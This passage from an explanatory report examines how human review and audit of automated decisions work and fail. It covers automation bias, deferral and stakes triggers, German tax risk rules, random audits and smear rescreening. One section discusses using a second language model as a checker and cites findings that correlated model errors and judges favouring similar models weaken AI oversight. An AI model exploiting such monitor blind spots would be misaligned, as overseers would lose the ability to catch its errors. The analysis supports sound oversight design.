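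Experience gave less protection in a Swedish study of breast radiologists, all with more than five years in the field. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had them read mammograms without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it. With AI, they changed 168 assessments from positive to negative, including 111 of healthy women and 57 of women who had cancer.

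One possible solution is to hide the software's answer on flagged cases. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people to look for animals in wildlife photographs an AI had found too uncertain to classify. People were right 58.4% of the time when told nothing about the AI, and 61.9% when told only that it had deferred to them. Perhaps those who were told expected a difficult image and concentrated harder. On images the AI had got wrong, accuracy fell to 41.9% when people saw its answer but were not told it had deferred, compared with about 51% in the other conditions.

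Hiding only some of the answers may be riskier. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested 259 clinicians on patients who were short of breath and could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. An AI assessed each condition separately, but for some conditions it displayed only the message "the model defers to you". The researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, so this trigger was better than any real one could be.

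Clinicians still failed to treat 42% of the withheld conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. Their overall accuracy on these conditions was 55%, compared with 50% when they saw the wrong predictions and 62% without AI, although the difference between 55% and 62% could be due to chance. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a deferral was not an opinion. They may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent, or paid more attention to the conditions for which the AI showed a result.

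When software fills in most of a form and leaves the doubtful fields to a clerk, the clerk may not consider those fields the way they would if the whole form were blank.

### A queue of unusual cases

A self-assessment trigger also changes the mix of cases that reviewers see. Half of the women in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study had cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening. When the hospital's radiologists read these mammograms during routine screening, they detected 61% of the cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. The study's radiologists, reading the same mammograms without AI, detected 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women. They weren't told how common cancer was in the set, but the researchers think they gradually noticed and unconsciously became more likely to suspect it. Different radiologists did the two readings under different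 conditions, so the mix of cases may not explain the whole difference.

Suppose that a benefits agency's reviewers changed in the same way when they saw only flagged claims, and that 200 of 1,000 flagged decisions were wrong. At the routine-screening rates, reviewers would correct 122 of the wrong decisions and wrongly change 16 of the 800 right ones, leaving 94 errors. At the rates from the study, they would correct 162 but wrongly change 264, leaving 302 errors, more than the software's original 200. These rates come from a different task, in which a false alarm leads to more tests rather than a final decision. But the example shows why an agency shouldn't judge its reviewers only by how many of the software's mistakes they correct.

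Reviewers who see only flagged claims also have no ordinary ones for comparison. A six-month gap in someone's work history may look suspicious to a reviewer who doesn't know that the software approves hundreds of claims with similar gaps. The agency could mix in ordinary claims, but errors would then be rarer in the queue. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) notes that people miss a high proportion of things that appear only rarely. If 20% of flagged decisions and 1% of unflagged ones are wrong, adding one unflagged claim for each flagged one reduces the share of errors to about 10%, and adding nine reduces it to about 3%.

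Staff who handle unflagged claims later may be reassured by the absence of a flag, as the specialists seem to have been by unmarked mammograms. An official who notices something odd while arranging a payment may assume that the software would have flagged a real problem.

### Skill after routine use

Reviewers may also lose skills they use less often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this in only one study, published by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025. Four Polish colonoscopy centers had introduced AI that helps doctors spot adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the change and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.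 The study had no randomized comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of procedures before the period and 27.2% after it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, but the apparent lasting gain disappeared when the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors. The results don't rule out some loss of skill among the experienced doctors, with a fall of up to about five percentage points still possible.

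Both studies concern AI that assists a doctor throughout a procedure. People who review only flagged cases get much more practice with difficult cases than with ordinary ones, and neither study tested how that affects their skills. Any loss of skill would matter most if the software failed and staff had to decide every case themselves.

### Whether review can be repaired

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that, according to the vast majority of research, people cannot reliably protect against an algorithm's errors in the way that policies expect. Green thinks that requiring oversight anyway makes matters worse, because it makes a flawed system seem safe to adopt and makes vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm the system does. Green would instead require an agency to show evidence that its oversight works,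 and to obtain public approval, before it uses an algorithm.

Responding to the findings about facial recognition, for example, a Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey, "There is human involvement in every step of the process". Officers have to compare the faces themselves, and they may well catch many wrong matches. But the statement doesn't include the number they catch, and both the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose the current threshold.

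Some of the experiments suggest that better working methods can improve review. In Kunar's study, people who searched a mammogram before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer cancers than people who saw the marks from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. An agency could have reviewers record their own decision before they see the software's, and Texas already has people score essays blind. However, an operator that wants independent judgement has to give up some of the time saved by showing reviewers the software's results. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, showing radiologists the AI's results cut the average time for two people to read a mammogram from 21 seconds to 13.

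Independent reviewers can also reject good advice. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers missed a cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings. In 13 of those, the AI had correctly flagged the cancer, but the second reader dismissed the flag. In the other 32, the first reader had also missed the cancer.

U.S. Bank's investigators found plenty to report when they looked below the alert limits, but they had no power to change those limits, so their judgement does not seem to have been the main problem. In December 2009 the officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering program warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin", and asked again in April 2010 to discuss hiring more. The chief compliance officer instead limited the monitoring to what the existing staff could handle. The U.S. Department of Justice later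 asked a court to make the bank meet FinCEN annually for two years, to explain why its staffing was sufficient and report on independent testing of its monitoring. This would give the bank's management a reason to listen to warnings about staffing.

Green's argument is strongest against rules that merely require a person to be involved, and weaker against an operator that gives reviewers enough time and authority and can show that they catch errors. The operator could test whether reviewers catch errors by adding known wrong decisions to the queue and publishing the share they correct, much as the Massachusetts essay contractor tests its raters with pre-scored responses.

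## Triggers that do not rely on the system's self-assessment

An independent trigger may respond to the type of case, the amount at stake, the outcome, a request from the person affected, an official's choice or a conflicting result from a second model. It can catch errors that the system made with high confidence, but it can also miss cases, depending on what sets it off and who controls it.

### Categories fixed in advance

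In an earlier example, a benefits agency's software was wrong on 2% of its unflagged decisions about ordinary claims and 20% of those about claims from self-employed people. Suppose 900 of its 9,000 unflagged claims come from self-employed people. The software gets 180 of those wrong, along with 162 of the other 8,100. If officials decide every claim from a self-employed person, the agency adds 900 reviews and catches more than half of the errors that its threshold missed. But the agency has to know that the software does badly on these claims before it can write the rule, and the rule doesn't catch the other 162 errors.

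Finnish law limits what public authorities can automate by category. As Job Market Finland's *Instructions and support* explains, section 53e of the Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority decide a matter automatically if nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration, or if a person has already considered the parts that do. For example, an official might judge whether someone had a good reason for applying late, and software might then calculate the payment.

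The same section defines an automated decision as one that no natural person has reviewed and approved. This applies to each decision separately, so a Finnish agency whose officials had reviewed 1,000 flagged decisions couldn't describe its 9,000 unflagged ones as human decisions. The legislation took effect on May 1, 2023, according to Finnish Customs, which does not automate sanctions against customers. While the bill was before parliament, Hirvonen (2023) noted that it covered only rule-based automation. It was therefore not meant to let authorities hand decisions to a model that learns from past cases.

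Finland's Legal Register Centre automatically grants some people more time to pay what they owe if their applications meet a list of conditions. Its *Decisions on the use of automation* requires, among other things, that the applicant has complied with any earlier payment decisions and has sent only one application that day. An employee handles any application that fails a condition. A self-assessment trigger usually leaves a case to the software unless something marks it as doubtful, so a case that nobody anticipated is more likely to reach a person under the Finnish approach.

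But a list of conditions can't detect a fact that none of the conditions covers. An applicant might meet every condition and still propose a payment schedule that depends on a job they are about to lose. The authority also has a lot of control over the list. The Finnish Immigration Service's *Automated decision* says that the service writes the rules its system uses to check whether an application meets the legal requirements. The law sets the outer limit, but the authority first has to judge which matters need individual consideration.

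Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, about each planned system. The score places the whole system in one of four levels, which range from Level I, where effects on people are small, brief and reversible, to Level IV, where they are very serious and irreversible. Systems at Levels I and II can make decisions without direct human involvement, but at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision in every case.

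This rule requires a human decision in every case at the upper levels and in none at the lower levels, however unusual the case. The department also scores its own system. Level III starts just above 50% of the maximum impact score, and a department that reports enough safeguards gets a 15% deduction. A system that scores 58% for its impact can therefore drop from Level III to Level II, where the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision. The safeguards may be good without including anyone who reads the cases.

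### High stakes and adverse outcomes

Another kind of rule sends a case to a person because a mistake would be expensive. With a $20 review and a $400 mistake, Chow's rule gave a cut-off of 5%. If a mistake costs $50,000, the cut-off falls to 0.04%, so the agency should review every case with a confidence score below 99.96%. To show that its software is that reliable, the agency would need to check about 7,500 high-scoring cases without finding an error. It is simpler to have a person decide every case above a certain amount.

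A stakes trigger works only if the amount is right. If software misreads a $50,000 claim as $5,000, the claim may fall below the limit for review. The trigger also doesn't send small cases to review, although a $400 mistake can be serious for someone living on benefits, and 1,000 such mistakes cost as much as eight $50,000 mistakes.

US health insurance rules require human review based on a decision's outcome. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within the federal insurance program for older and disabled people. Federal regulations require a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise to review the decision before such a plan refuses care, fully or partly, as medically unnecessary. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, and allows only licensed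 clinicians to make that judgement. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, using independent medical judgement.

Suppose an insurer's software processes 10,000 treatment requests. It proposes to deny 800, 80 of them wrongly, and approves 9,200, 150 of them wrongly. Clinicians review all 800 proposed denials, including those the software scored at 99% confidence, so they have a chance to correct all 80 mistakes, but they don't see any of the 150 wrongful approvals. Some of those patients may have operations that don't help them, which other customers will help pay for.

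This gap is there for good reasons: a wrongful denial can leave someone untreated, and the patient's own doctor has usually judged that the treatment is needed. The EU made a similar choice in its travel authorization system. But an insurer that followed a denial rule perfectly would still not know whether its approvals were correct.

The trigger still depends on the software's output, though not on its confidence. If engineers adjust the software so that it proposes 400 denials instead of 800, clinicians see half as many cases, and the software decides the other 400. Software could also avoid a formal denial by repeatedly asking for more documents, which is presumably why California's law also mentions delay.

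Requiring human review of certain outcomes, such as denied claims, doesn't ensure that the review is careful. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) reported that doctors at the insurer had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer had first picked out claims where the diagnosis didn't match Cigna's list of accepted reasons for the test or procedure. Cigna disputed the account. If the figures are right, the trigger sent every case to a doctor, but the doctors can't have exercised much judgement.

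### Four ways to reach a German tax official

German tax law combines several triggers. Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code (Abgabenordnung) lets tax offices issue, correct or cancel assessments entirely by computer, as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The law treats the tax office as having made up its mind when the computer finishes processing. A return can reach an official in four ways:

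- Risk management software flags it.
- The software selects it at random.
- An official chooses it.
- The taxpayer gives a reason for an official to look at it.

Section 88(5) governs the first three. Tax authorities don't have to use risk management software, but if they do, officials must examine the cases it flags. The software must also select enough cases at random for a comprehensive review, and officials must be able to choose others. The authorities must regularly check whether the software is achieving its purpose.

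*Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, the audit court of the state of Rhineland-Palatinate, describes software that flags signs that the state might lose tax revenue, such as an item the taxpayer has never declared before or a figure very different from the previous year's. If there are no flags, the computer can issue the assessment without any official knowing what the return contains. If there are, it displays instructions, and officials are generally supposed to deal only with those.

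A rule that flags every first-time item is an independent trigger, because it doesn't use the software's confidence. A machine learning model that predicts which returns contain errors would be closer to a self-assessment trigger, because it would in effect estimate how likely the computer is to issue a wrong tax assessment if no official steps in. Braun Binder (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, thought the German systems were probably based on AI, but the technical details are secret.

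Both kinds of flag also depend on what the authorities set the software to look for. Software set to find lost revenue is unlikely to flag a taxpayer who has forgotten to claim a deduction, although section 88 also requires tax offices to consider facts in the taxpayer's favor.

Officials can make up for some of this by choosing cases to review themselves. Someone who has just found a false invoice from a builder can pull the returns of the builder's other customers, even if the software rated them as routine. *Desk audit under German tax procedure law* (2026), a briefing by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), says that tax offices may examine a case on their own initiative at any time within the limitation period. They can also issue an assessment that stays open for later review, as they usually do for businesses.

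But officials need a reason to choose one return over another, and they may never see the returns that the computer handles. As more cases go through automatically, officials will have fewer chances to notice something odd. Letting officials choose freely also allows for prejudice. An official who distrusts restaurant owners can examine their returns more often and will then find more errors, which may seem to confirm the suspicion.

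### When taxpayers ask for a person

Section 150(7) lets taxpayers trigger human review themselves. If a return could lead to a fully automated assessment, it must have a section or field where taxpayers can enter information that they think calls for an official. Under section 155(4), an entry there counts as a reason for an official to handle the case, so taxpayers don't have to wait for a wrong assessment and then challenge it.

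This trigger is particularly useful for facts that the form leaves out. In the earlier example, benefit claimants whose partners had recently moved in could have said so in a free-text field. A taxpayer with an unusual arrangement for working from home can explain it there instead of choosing the closest option on the form.

But the taxpayer has to know that the fact matters and want the tax office to know it. People who realize they have overpaid have a good reason to use the field, but people who have underpaid usually don't, whether or not they did it deliberately. The field also favors taxpayers who can afford an adviser. If advisers added a note to every return as a precaution, officials would face a long queue of routine cases.

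Taxpayers also have to check the figures that employers, pension funds and health insurers report directly to the tax authorities. The *Fiscal Code of Germany*, the Federal Ministry of Finance's official English translation from 2017, treats these figures as the taxpayer's own unless the taxpayer enters something different. The current German text adds that the paper form must identify the items as electronically reported data or, for electronic returns, that the authorities must have made the data available for the taxpayer to retrieve. This makes an employer's mistake easier to spot, but taxpayers who don't look will still adopt the mistake as their own.

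### Random cases that officials treated like the rest

Random selection can catch errors that neither the flags nor the taxpayer would reveal. It works only if officials look beyond the flags, and in Rhineland-Palatinate they often didn't. The audit court examined 488 income tax assessments from the random selection and found deficiencies in 293 (60%). Some assessments were wrong, and in other cases officials had not investigated the facts well enough. Overall, tax offices had set the tax about €175,000 too low. They had taken steps to establish the facts in only about one case in five.

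The court saw no difference in scope or depth between these supposedly comprehensive reviews and ordinary ones, in which officials only follow the software's instructions. The state tax office replied that most of the cases dated from before it had trained staff to handle them, and that results had since improved.

Poor review of the random cases also affects the software, because working groups of federal and state officials rely largely on these cases to judge how well the flags work and to find risks the flags miss. Suppose that 100 randomly selected returns contain 20 errors, and the software has flagged 8 of them. A thorough reviewer finds all 20 and reports that the flags missed 12. A reviewer who looks only at the flagged items finds just those 8, so the software appears to have missed nothing, even though the returns were selected at random.

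Bavaria had similar problems. According to the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), the state's finance ministry decided in 2022 not to set up special quality teams for random cases because there was no evidence across the states that such teams helped. The audit court pointed out that no such evidence could be expected, since only North Rhine-Westphalia had these teams. The ministry later covered the subject at a conference and in training, and by June 2025 the court considered its concerns largely addressed. Its follow-up report gives no new error rate, so it is hard to tell how much the reviews improved.

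### Secret risk rules

Section 88(5) forbids publishing details of the risk software if doing so could endanger consistent and lawful taxation. Tax authorities can also keep secret some of their instructions for investigating groups of cases, on the same grounds. If taxpayers knew, for example, that the software ignored travel expenses below €1,000, many would claim €990.

Several organizations objected before the law passed in 2016. Lutter and Kreth (2015), in a statement for the German judges' association, argued that secret instructions and secret risk systems moved too much of the legislature's power to the executive. The union ver.di pointed out that the unpublished instructions could also specify which cases officials should not examine. Brandt, in a statement for the Deutscher Finanzgerichtstag, an association concerned with tax litigation, read the Federal Constitutional Court's case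 law to mean that general rules violate the constitution if they exclude or limit substantive checks without regard to the individual case.

The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, doubted that secrecy would prevent manipulation. Insiders who know the rules could use them on their own returns or help others do so. The club also thought the details were unlikely to stay secret for long, because someone could make so much money from them.

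These objections weaken the case for relying on secret flags alone, though they don't justify publishing every limit, which would make manipulation even easier. Random selection is much harder to exploit, because even a taxpayer who knows exactly how it works can't tell whose return it will select. The authorities could also publish the results of random reviews without revealing the rules. The Rhineland-Palatinate court did something similar when it inspected the files and published an error rate.

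### A second model that can object

An operator can also have a second model check every decision and send a case to a person when it disagrees with the first. This trigger ignores the first model's confidence, and it can run on every case at little cost. If reviewers correct every error that reaches them, the error rate that remains is:

first model's error rate × chance that the second model fails to object to an error

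Suppose the first model is wrong on 4% of 10,000 cases, or 400 cases. If the second model misses 10% of these errors, 40 remain, or 0.4% of all cases. If it misses 60%, 240 remain, or 2.4%. If the second model also flags 5% of the 9,600 correct decisions, it adds 480 false alarms to the review queue, more than the number of real errors it catches in either case (360 or 160).

If the second model is wrong on 10% of all cases, the remaining error rate could still be higher than 0.4%, because the same confusing wording or missing fact may mislead both models. The 0.4% estimate is correct only if the second model is no more likely to fail on the first model's errors than on other cases. The operator needs to measure how often the second model fails on cases the first got wrong, which requires known answers for some of the cases where the two models agree.

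*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong options, independent guesses would match only a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to share more errors, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even across developers.

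That 60% covers only cases where both models are wrong, so a second model would miss a smaller share of the first model's errors. If the second model is wrong on half of those errors and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of that half, it misses 30% of the first model's errors. The remaining error rate in the example would then be 1.2%, three times what the operator expected.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models improved, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A more capable checker may therefore make fewer mistakes overall but still be poor at catching the first model's mistakes.

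Two of the 2026 experiments on confidence scores also contain evidence of shared difficulty. In Yorke's test, all eight GPT-4o setups got 191 parliamentary questions wrong in the same way, and these made up about half of each setup's errors. Comparing the setups with one another would not have revealed those errors. Some of the human labels may have been mistaken, but using the same model eight times clearly provides much less protection than eight independent checks.

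Li and colleagues' results imply that GPT-6 was wrong on about 17% of the pairs that the cheaper model, JEV, had flagged as uncertain and about 3% of the others. The same pairs tended to be hard for both models. But GPT-6 also made about 37 mistakes on the unflagged pairs, where JEV made about 22, so it must have disagreed with at least 15 of JEV's correct answers there. An operator who automatically accepted the stronger model's answer whenever the two disagreed would have replaced those correct answers with wrong ones. It is safer to have a person review the pairs on which the models disagree.

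A second model can also flag too many good outputs, as Qwen did in Chen and colleagues' restaurant test. It missed almost no errors, but it would have sent most of the good recommendations to a person for review.

### Degrees of independence

A trigger can be independent of the system's confidence but still share its other weaknesses, such as gaps in its data. Two models that read the same benefit form will both miss a partner whom the form doesn't mention, even if different companies built them. A simple comparison with another source may be more useful than a second model. German tax software, for instance, compares the wages on a return with those the employer reported. The school bus cameras in Austin provided a similar check on Waymo's cars.

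Outside data can be wrong too. In almost 40% of the cases that the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz examined, the tax offices' records did not match what taxpayers had declared. Some comparisons between years were impossible because staff had entered the same item under different codes. A flag for unusual changes from the previous year can't work properly with such records.

A trigger that uses a different method from the first model helps when the data is sound but the model draws the wrong conclusion from it. A written rule that sends every claim from a self-employed person to an official won't repeat a bias that the model learned from old decisions, whereas a second model trained on the same decisions probably will. The people who write the rule may share the bias, though, particularly if they also made the old decisions.

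An operator who controls a trigger can weaken it even if it works. Rhineland-Palatinate's tax office cut its random selection rate from 3% to 2%, the rate in the other states. With more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, the cut removed about 13,000 comprehensive reviews annually. The law did not prevent this because it requires only a "sufficient number". At U.S. Bank, the people who had to pay for money laundering investigations also controlled the limits on alerts. A fixed minimum in legislation would be harder to cut, but also harder to adjust if it proved wasteful.

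A reviewer who is separate from the automated system may still gain from a particular answer. In January 2026, the US government began a trial called WISeR, in which technology companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments under traditional Medicare. A licensed clinician must make any decision against payment. The companies earn a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for the quality of their work. The clinician's review does not depend on the software's confidence, but it takes place inside a business that earns more when it refuses more requests. The patient and the treating doctor have the opposite interest, so they are more likely to point out a wrongful refusal than a wrongful approval.

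## Random audit of the cases nobody flagged

A random audit picks cases by chance, whereas most triggers pick them for a reason, such as a low score, a large amount or a note from the taxpayer. If the benefits agency draws 300 of its 9,000 unflagged cases by lottery, a wrong decision is as likely to be selected as a right one, even if its confidence score is 99.9%. The agency's review records don't include the error rate for unflagged cases, but the rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of it.

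### From 300 cases to 9,000

If the reviewers find no errors in the 300 audited cases, the true error rate may still be above zero. If the software were wrong on 1% of unflagged cases, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. The agency can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, which means at most 90 errors among the unflagged cases. Reviewers had already found 200 errors among the 1,000 flagged cases, so the trigger caught at least 69% of all errors (200 out of 290). Before the audit, the agency could not have ruled out a share as low as 10%.

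If the reviewers find 15 errors instead, the best estimate is 5%, or 450 errors. The Clopper-Pearson method gives a 95% confidence interval from 2.8% to 8.1%, or about 250 to 730 errors:

| Errors in the sample of 300 | Best estimate for all 9,000 | 95% range | Share of all errors the trigger caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | up to 90 | at least 69% |
| 3 | 90 | 19 to 260 | 43% to 91% |
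| 15 | 450 | 250 to 730 | 22% to 44% |

The agency needs about four times as many reviews to halve the width of the range. If it found 60 errors in 1,200 cases, the estimate would still be 450, but the range would shrink to about 350 to 575. The number of unflagged cases matters much less. With 900,000 decisions, a sample of 300 with no errors would still give an upper limit of about 1% on the error rate, although that would be 9,000 errors.

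At $20 a review, the smaller audit costs $6,000 and finds 15 errors. Spending the same money on 300 flagged cases would find about 60, so an agency with a fixed budget could reasonably object that the audit leaves some claimants worse off this year. But without the audit, the agency wouldn't know that flagged cases are four times as likely to be wrong.

### Rare errors and small groups

If the error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *n* gives the number of cases that must be reviewed without finding an error to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. For small *p*, *n* is close to 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

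| Error rate to rule out | Clean reviews needed |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% (one in 10,000) | 29,956 |

The last figure is more than three times the number of unflagged cases. If perfect reviewers read all 9,000, the agency would know exactly how many of this year's unflagged decisions were wrong. But even if they found no errors, the agency could only conclude that the software's underlying error rate, which is what matters for next year's claims, was below about one in 3,000.

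The 2025 fault in Massachusetts affected roughly one essay in 540. A random sample of 300 essays would have had a 57% chance of missing it completely, and the state would have needed about 1,600 for a 95% chance of including at least one affected essay. A random tenth of the state's 750,000 essays would have included about 140. (Texas does send people a random sample of its essays.)

An audit that is large enough overall can include too few cases from a small group to estimate that group's error rate well. Suppose 450 of the 9,000 unflagged claims come from people who recently moved from abroad. A random sample of 300 will contain about 15 of these claims. If all 15 decisions are correct, the group's error rate could still be as high as 18%, or 81 wrong decisions. If one is wrong, the interval for the error rate runs from 0.2% to 32%. The agency could publish an overall error rate below 1%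 and know very little about how often its software decides these claims wrongly.

### Sampling some groups more heavily

The usual solution is stratified sampling. The agency divides the cases into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. In the earlier example, 900 of the unflagged claims came from self-employed people and 8,100 from everyone else. A simple random sample of 300 would include about 30 self-employed claimants. The agency could instead draw 150 from each group:

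| Group | Unflagged claims | Sampled | Errors found | Claims each one represents | Estimated errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-employed | 900 | 150 | 30 | 6 | 180 |
| Others | 8,100 | 150 | 3 | 54 | 162 |
| All | 9,000 | 300 | 33 | | 342 |

The raw error rate in the sample is 11% (33 out of 300), which greatly overestimates the rate among all unflagged claims because the sample contains so many self-employed people. The agency corrects for this by weighting each sampled claim by the number of claims it represents. The weighted estimate is 342 errors, or 3.8%.

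With 150 self-employed claimants in the sample, the interval for their error rate runs from about 14% to 27%. With only 30, and the same observed rate of 20%, it would run from 8% to 39%. In this example, sampling the self-employed heavily gives that extra detail without reducing overall precision, because errors are much more common among them. But the estimate for the others is very sensitive to single errors, and one more in that group would add 54 to the estimated total.

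The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses this design in its National Research Program, which audits a random sample of tax returns to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. Accounting Today's *National Research Program Provides Tax Gap Measure* describes the first round, in which the IRS selected about 46,000 returns and included extra high-income ones so that it could draw conclusions about that group. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, explains that the IRS traditionally grouped returns by features such as income, self-employment and tax credits, then selected at random within each group.

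The program has since shrunk to about 4,000 returns a year. The number of those returns that claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, has fallen from more than 2,500 to fewer than 500, which more than doubles the margin of error for that group.

Since tax year 2019, the IRS has also used AI models to help choose which returns to audit. For one sample of 1,500, the models help define groups of returns, but the IRS selects at random within each group, and every return has some chance of selection. A bad prediction can make the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. A second sample, usually of 2,500, contains returns that the models rate as likely to produce a large change in tax. The IRS should find more unpaid tax per audit in that sample, but the sample can't reveal unpaid tax on returns the models rate as low-risk.

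The benefits agency could use its confidence scores the way the first sample is used. It might draw half of its audit from the unflagged cases closest to the threshold, as long as it also included some with the highest scores and weighted the results.

### The list and the reviewers

An audit covers only the cases on the list from which the agency draws its sample, called the sampling frame, so every unflagged case has to be on that list. In Rhode Island, for example, software codes a blank page as "blank" without sending it to a person. If an upload fault turned some essays into blank pages, an audit of only the essays the engine had scored would miss them.

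Document-search software can have a similar gap. Reveal's *Evaluate Classifier*, a software manual, has users draw an audit sample by searching for documents with scores between zero and the threshold. This search might miss files that the software couldn't read and so couldn't score. The sample also stops being random if staff can't find 20 of the 300 files they drew and replace them with 20 that are easier to find. It is safer to report the 20 as missing and calculate how much the result would change if all of them were wrong.

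Reviewers should decide each case without seeing the software's answer, since people who see a wrong answer are more likely to give it themselves. They should also review each case in full. German tax officials often gave randomly selected returns no more attention than the others. One precaution is to mix the audited cases into the ordinary queue so that reviewers can't tell which cases are part of the audit.

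The agency should draw the sample only after the software has issued its decisions. Otherwise, whoever runs the system could handle the audited cases more carefully, and the audit would overstate the quality of service that other claimants receive.

### A reference decision worth trusting

An audit compares the software's answer with a reference decision, the answer the agency treats as correct. If the reference decision is wrong, the audit's result will be wrong too.

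Suppose the software is wrong on 2% of unflagged cases. Reviewers catch 80% of those errors but also wrongly object to 3% of the correct decisions. They will report an error rate of 0.8 × 2% + 0.03 × 98%, or about 4.5%. In a sample of 300, that is about 14 reported errors, of which only 5 are real. An agency that knows how often its reviewers make each kind of mistake can correct the result:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

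Here, that is (4.54% − 3%) / (80% − 3%), or 2%. To learn the two reviewer rates, the agency needs a more careful process to settle a smaller set of cases, such as a panel of senior officials with time to phone claimants. The set must include cases where the reviewer agreed with the software. If the panel rechecked only disagreements, it would remove the false alarms but never find the errors that both had missed.

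The tax audits show how large this correction can be. IRS examiners miss some underpayment, partly because their skill and experience vary, and the agency estimates the missed amount statistically. According to GAO, adding that amount raises the estimate of tax lost each year to underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion, which means nearly half of the total is underpayment that examiners missed.

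IRS officials told GAO that it was unclear whether the adjustment was too high or too low. If every examiner misses the same kind of evasion, the method can't detect it. In a small trial, the program's usual examiners and specialists in very wealthy taxpayers assessed the same returns with incomes above $30 million, and the two groups generally identified different potential problems. The IRS can't check its estimate by repeating the audits, because it may not audit the same taxpayer twice. A benefits agency can do this kind of check by having two officials decide the same claim, which doesn't trouble the claimant.

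Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest are more optimistic about imperfect reviewers in *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (2017). When they tested document-search methods, they had a well-designed random sample assessed independently, and their estimates remained valid despite uncertain human judgements. Such estimates are easiest to rely on when comparing two methods, because the same assessors' mistakes affect both. An agency measuring a single system's error rate has no second method to compare, so it has more need to measure its reviewers' mistakes.

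### Rescreening cervical smears

US laboratories were auditing unflagged cases long before most agencies had AI. A cytotechnologist, a specialist in examining cells, checks a cervical smear under a microscope and passes anything that looks abnormal to a pathologist. The laboratory can report a negative smear without a pathologist seeing it. As with a self-assessment trigger, the first reader's own judgement determines whether a second person reviews the case.

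Federal regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 require laboratories to rescreen at least 10% of the cases that cytotechnologists read as negative. Laboratories must select these cases at random from the total caseload and include some from women with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. They must finish the second reading before reporting those patients' results, and under federal guidance the first reader shouldn't know which slides will be chosen. If the second reader finds abnormal cells, the case goes to a pathologist, according to PathologyOutlines. New York State applies the 10% minimum to each cytotechnologist separately, according to the state's Wadsworth Center (2016).

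Rescreening a random tenth of negative smears corrects few errors directly. If a laboratory has 10,000 negative smears and 100 of them are actually abnormal, the sample will contain about 10 of those, and the other 90 women will be falsely reassured. The rule is more useful for monitoring staff, but the samples are small. A cytotechnologist with 5,000 negative smears a year would have 500 rescreened. If 5 turned out to be abnormal, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%, so it would take several years to tell whether the cytotechnologist was careless or unlucky.

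In 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration approved AutoPap 300 QC, a machine that scored smears people had already read as negative, so that laboratories could recheck the most suspicious ones for missed cases. If the top-scoring tenth contained 60 of the 100 missed cases, rescreening it would find six times as many as rescreening a random tenth. But the laboratory couldn't tell from those 60 whether 40 or 400 more remained among the lower-scoring slides.

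A version approved in 1998 read the smears first. It could mark up to 25% of them as needing no human review, and it selected at least 15% for a second human reading. The second reading could catch mistakes people made on the slides they examined, but to estimate how many of the unread smears were abnormal, a laboratory would have had to sample them at random.

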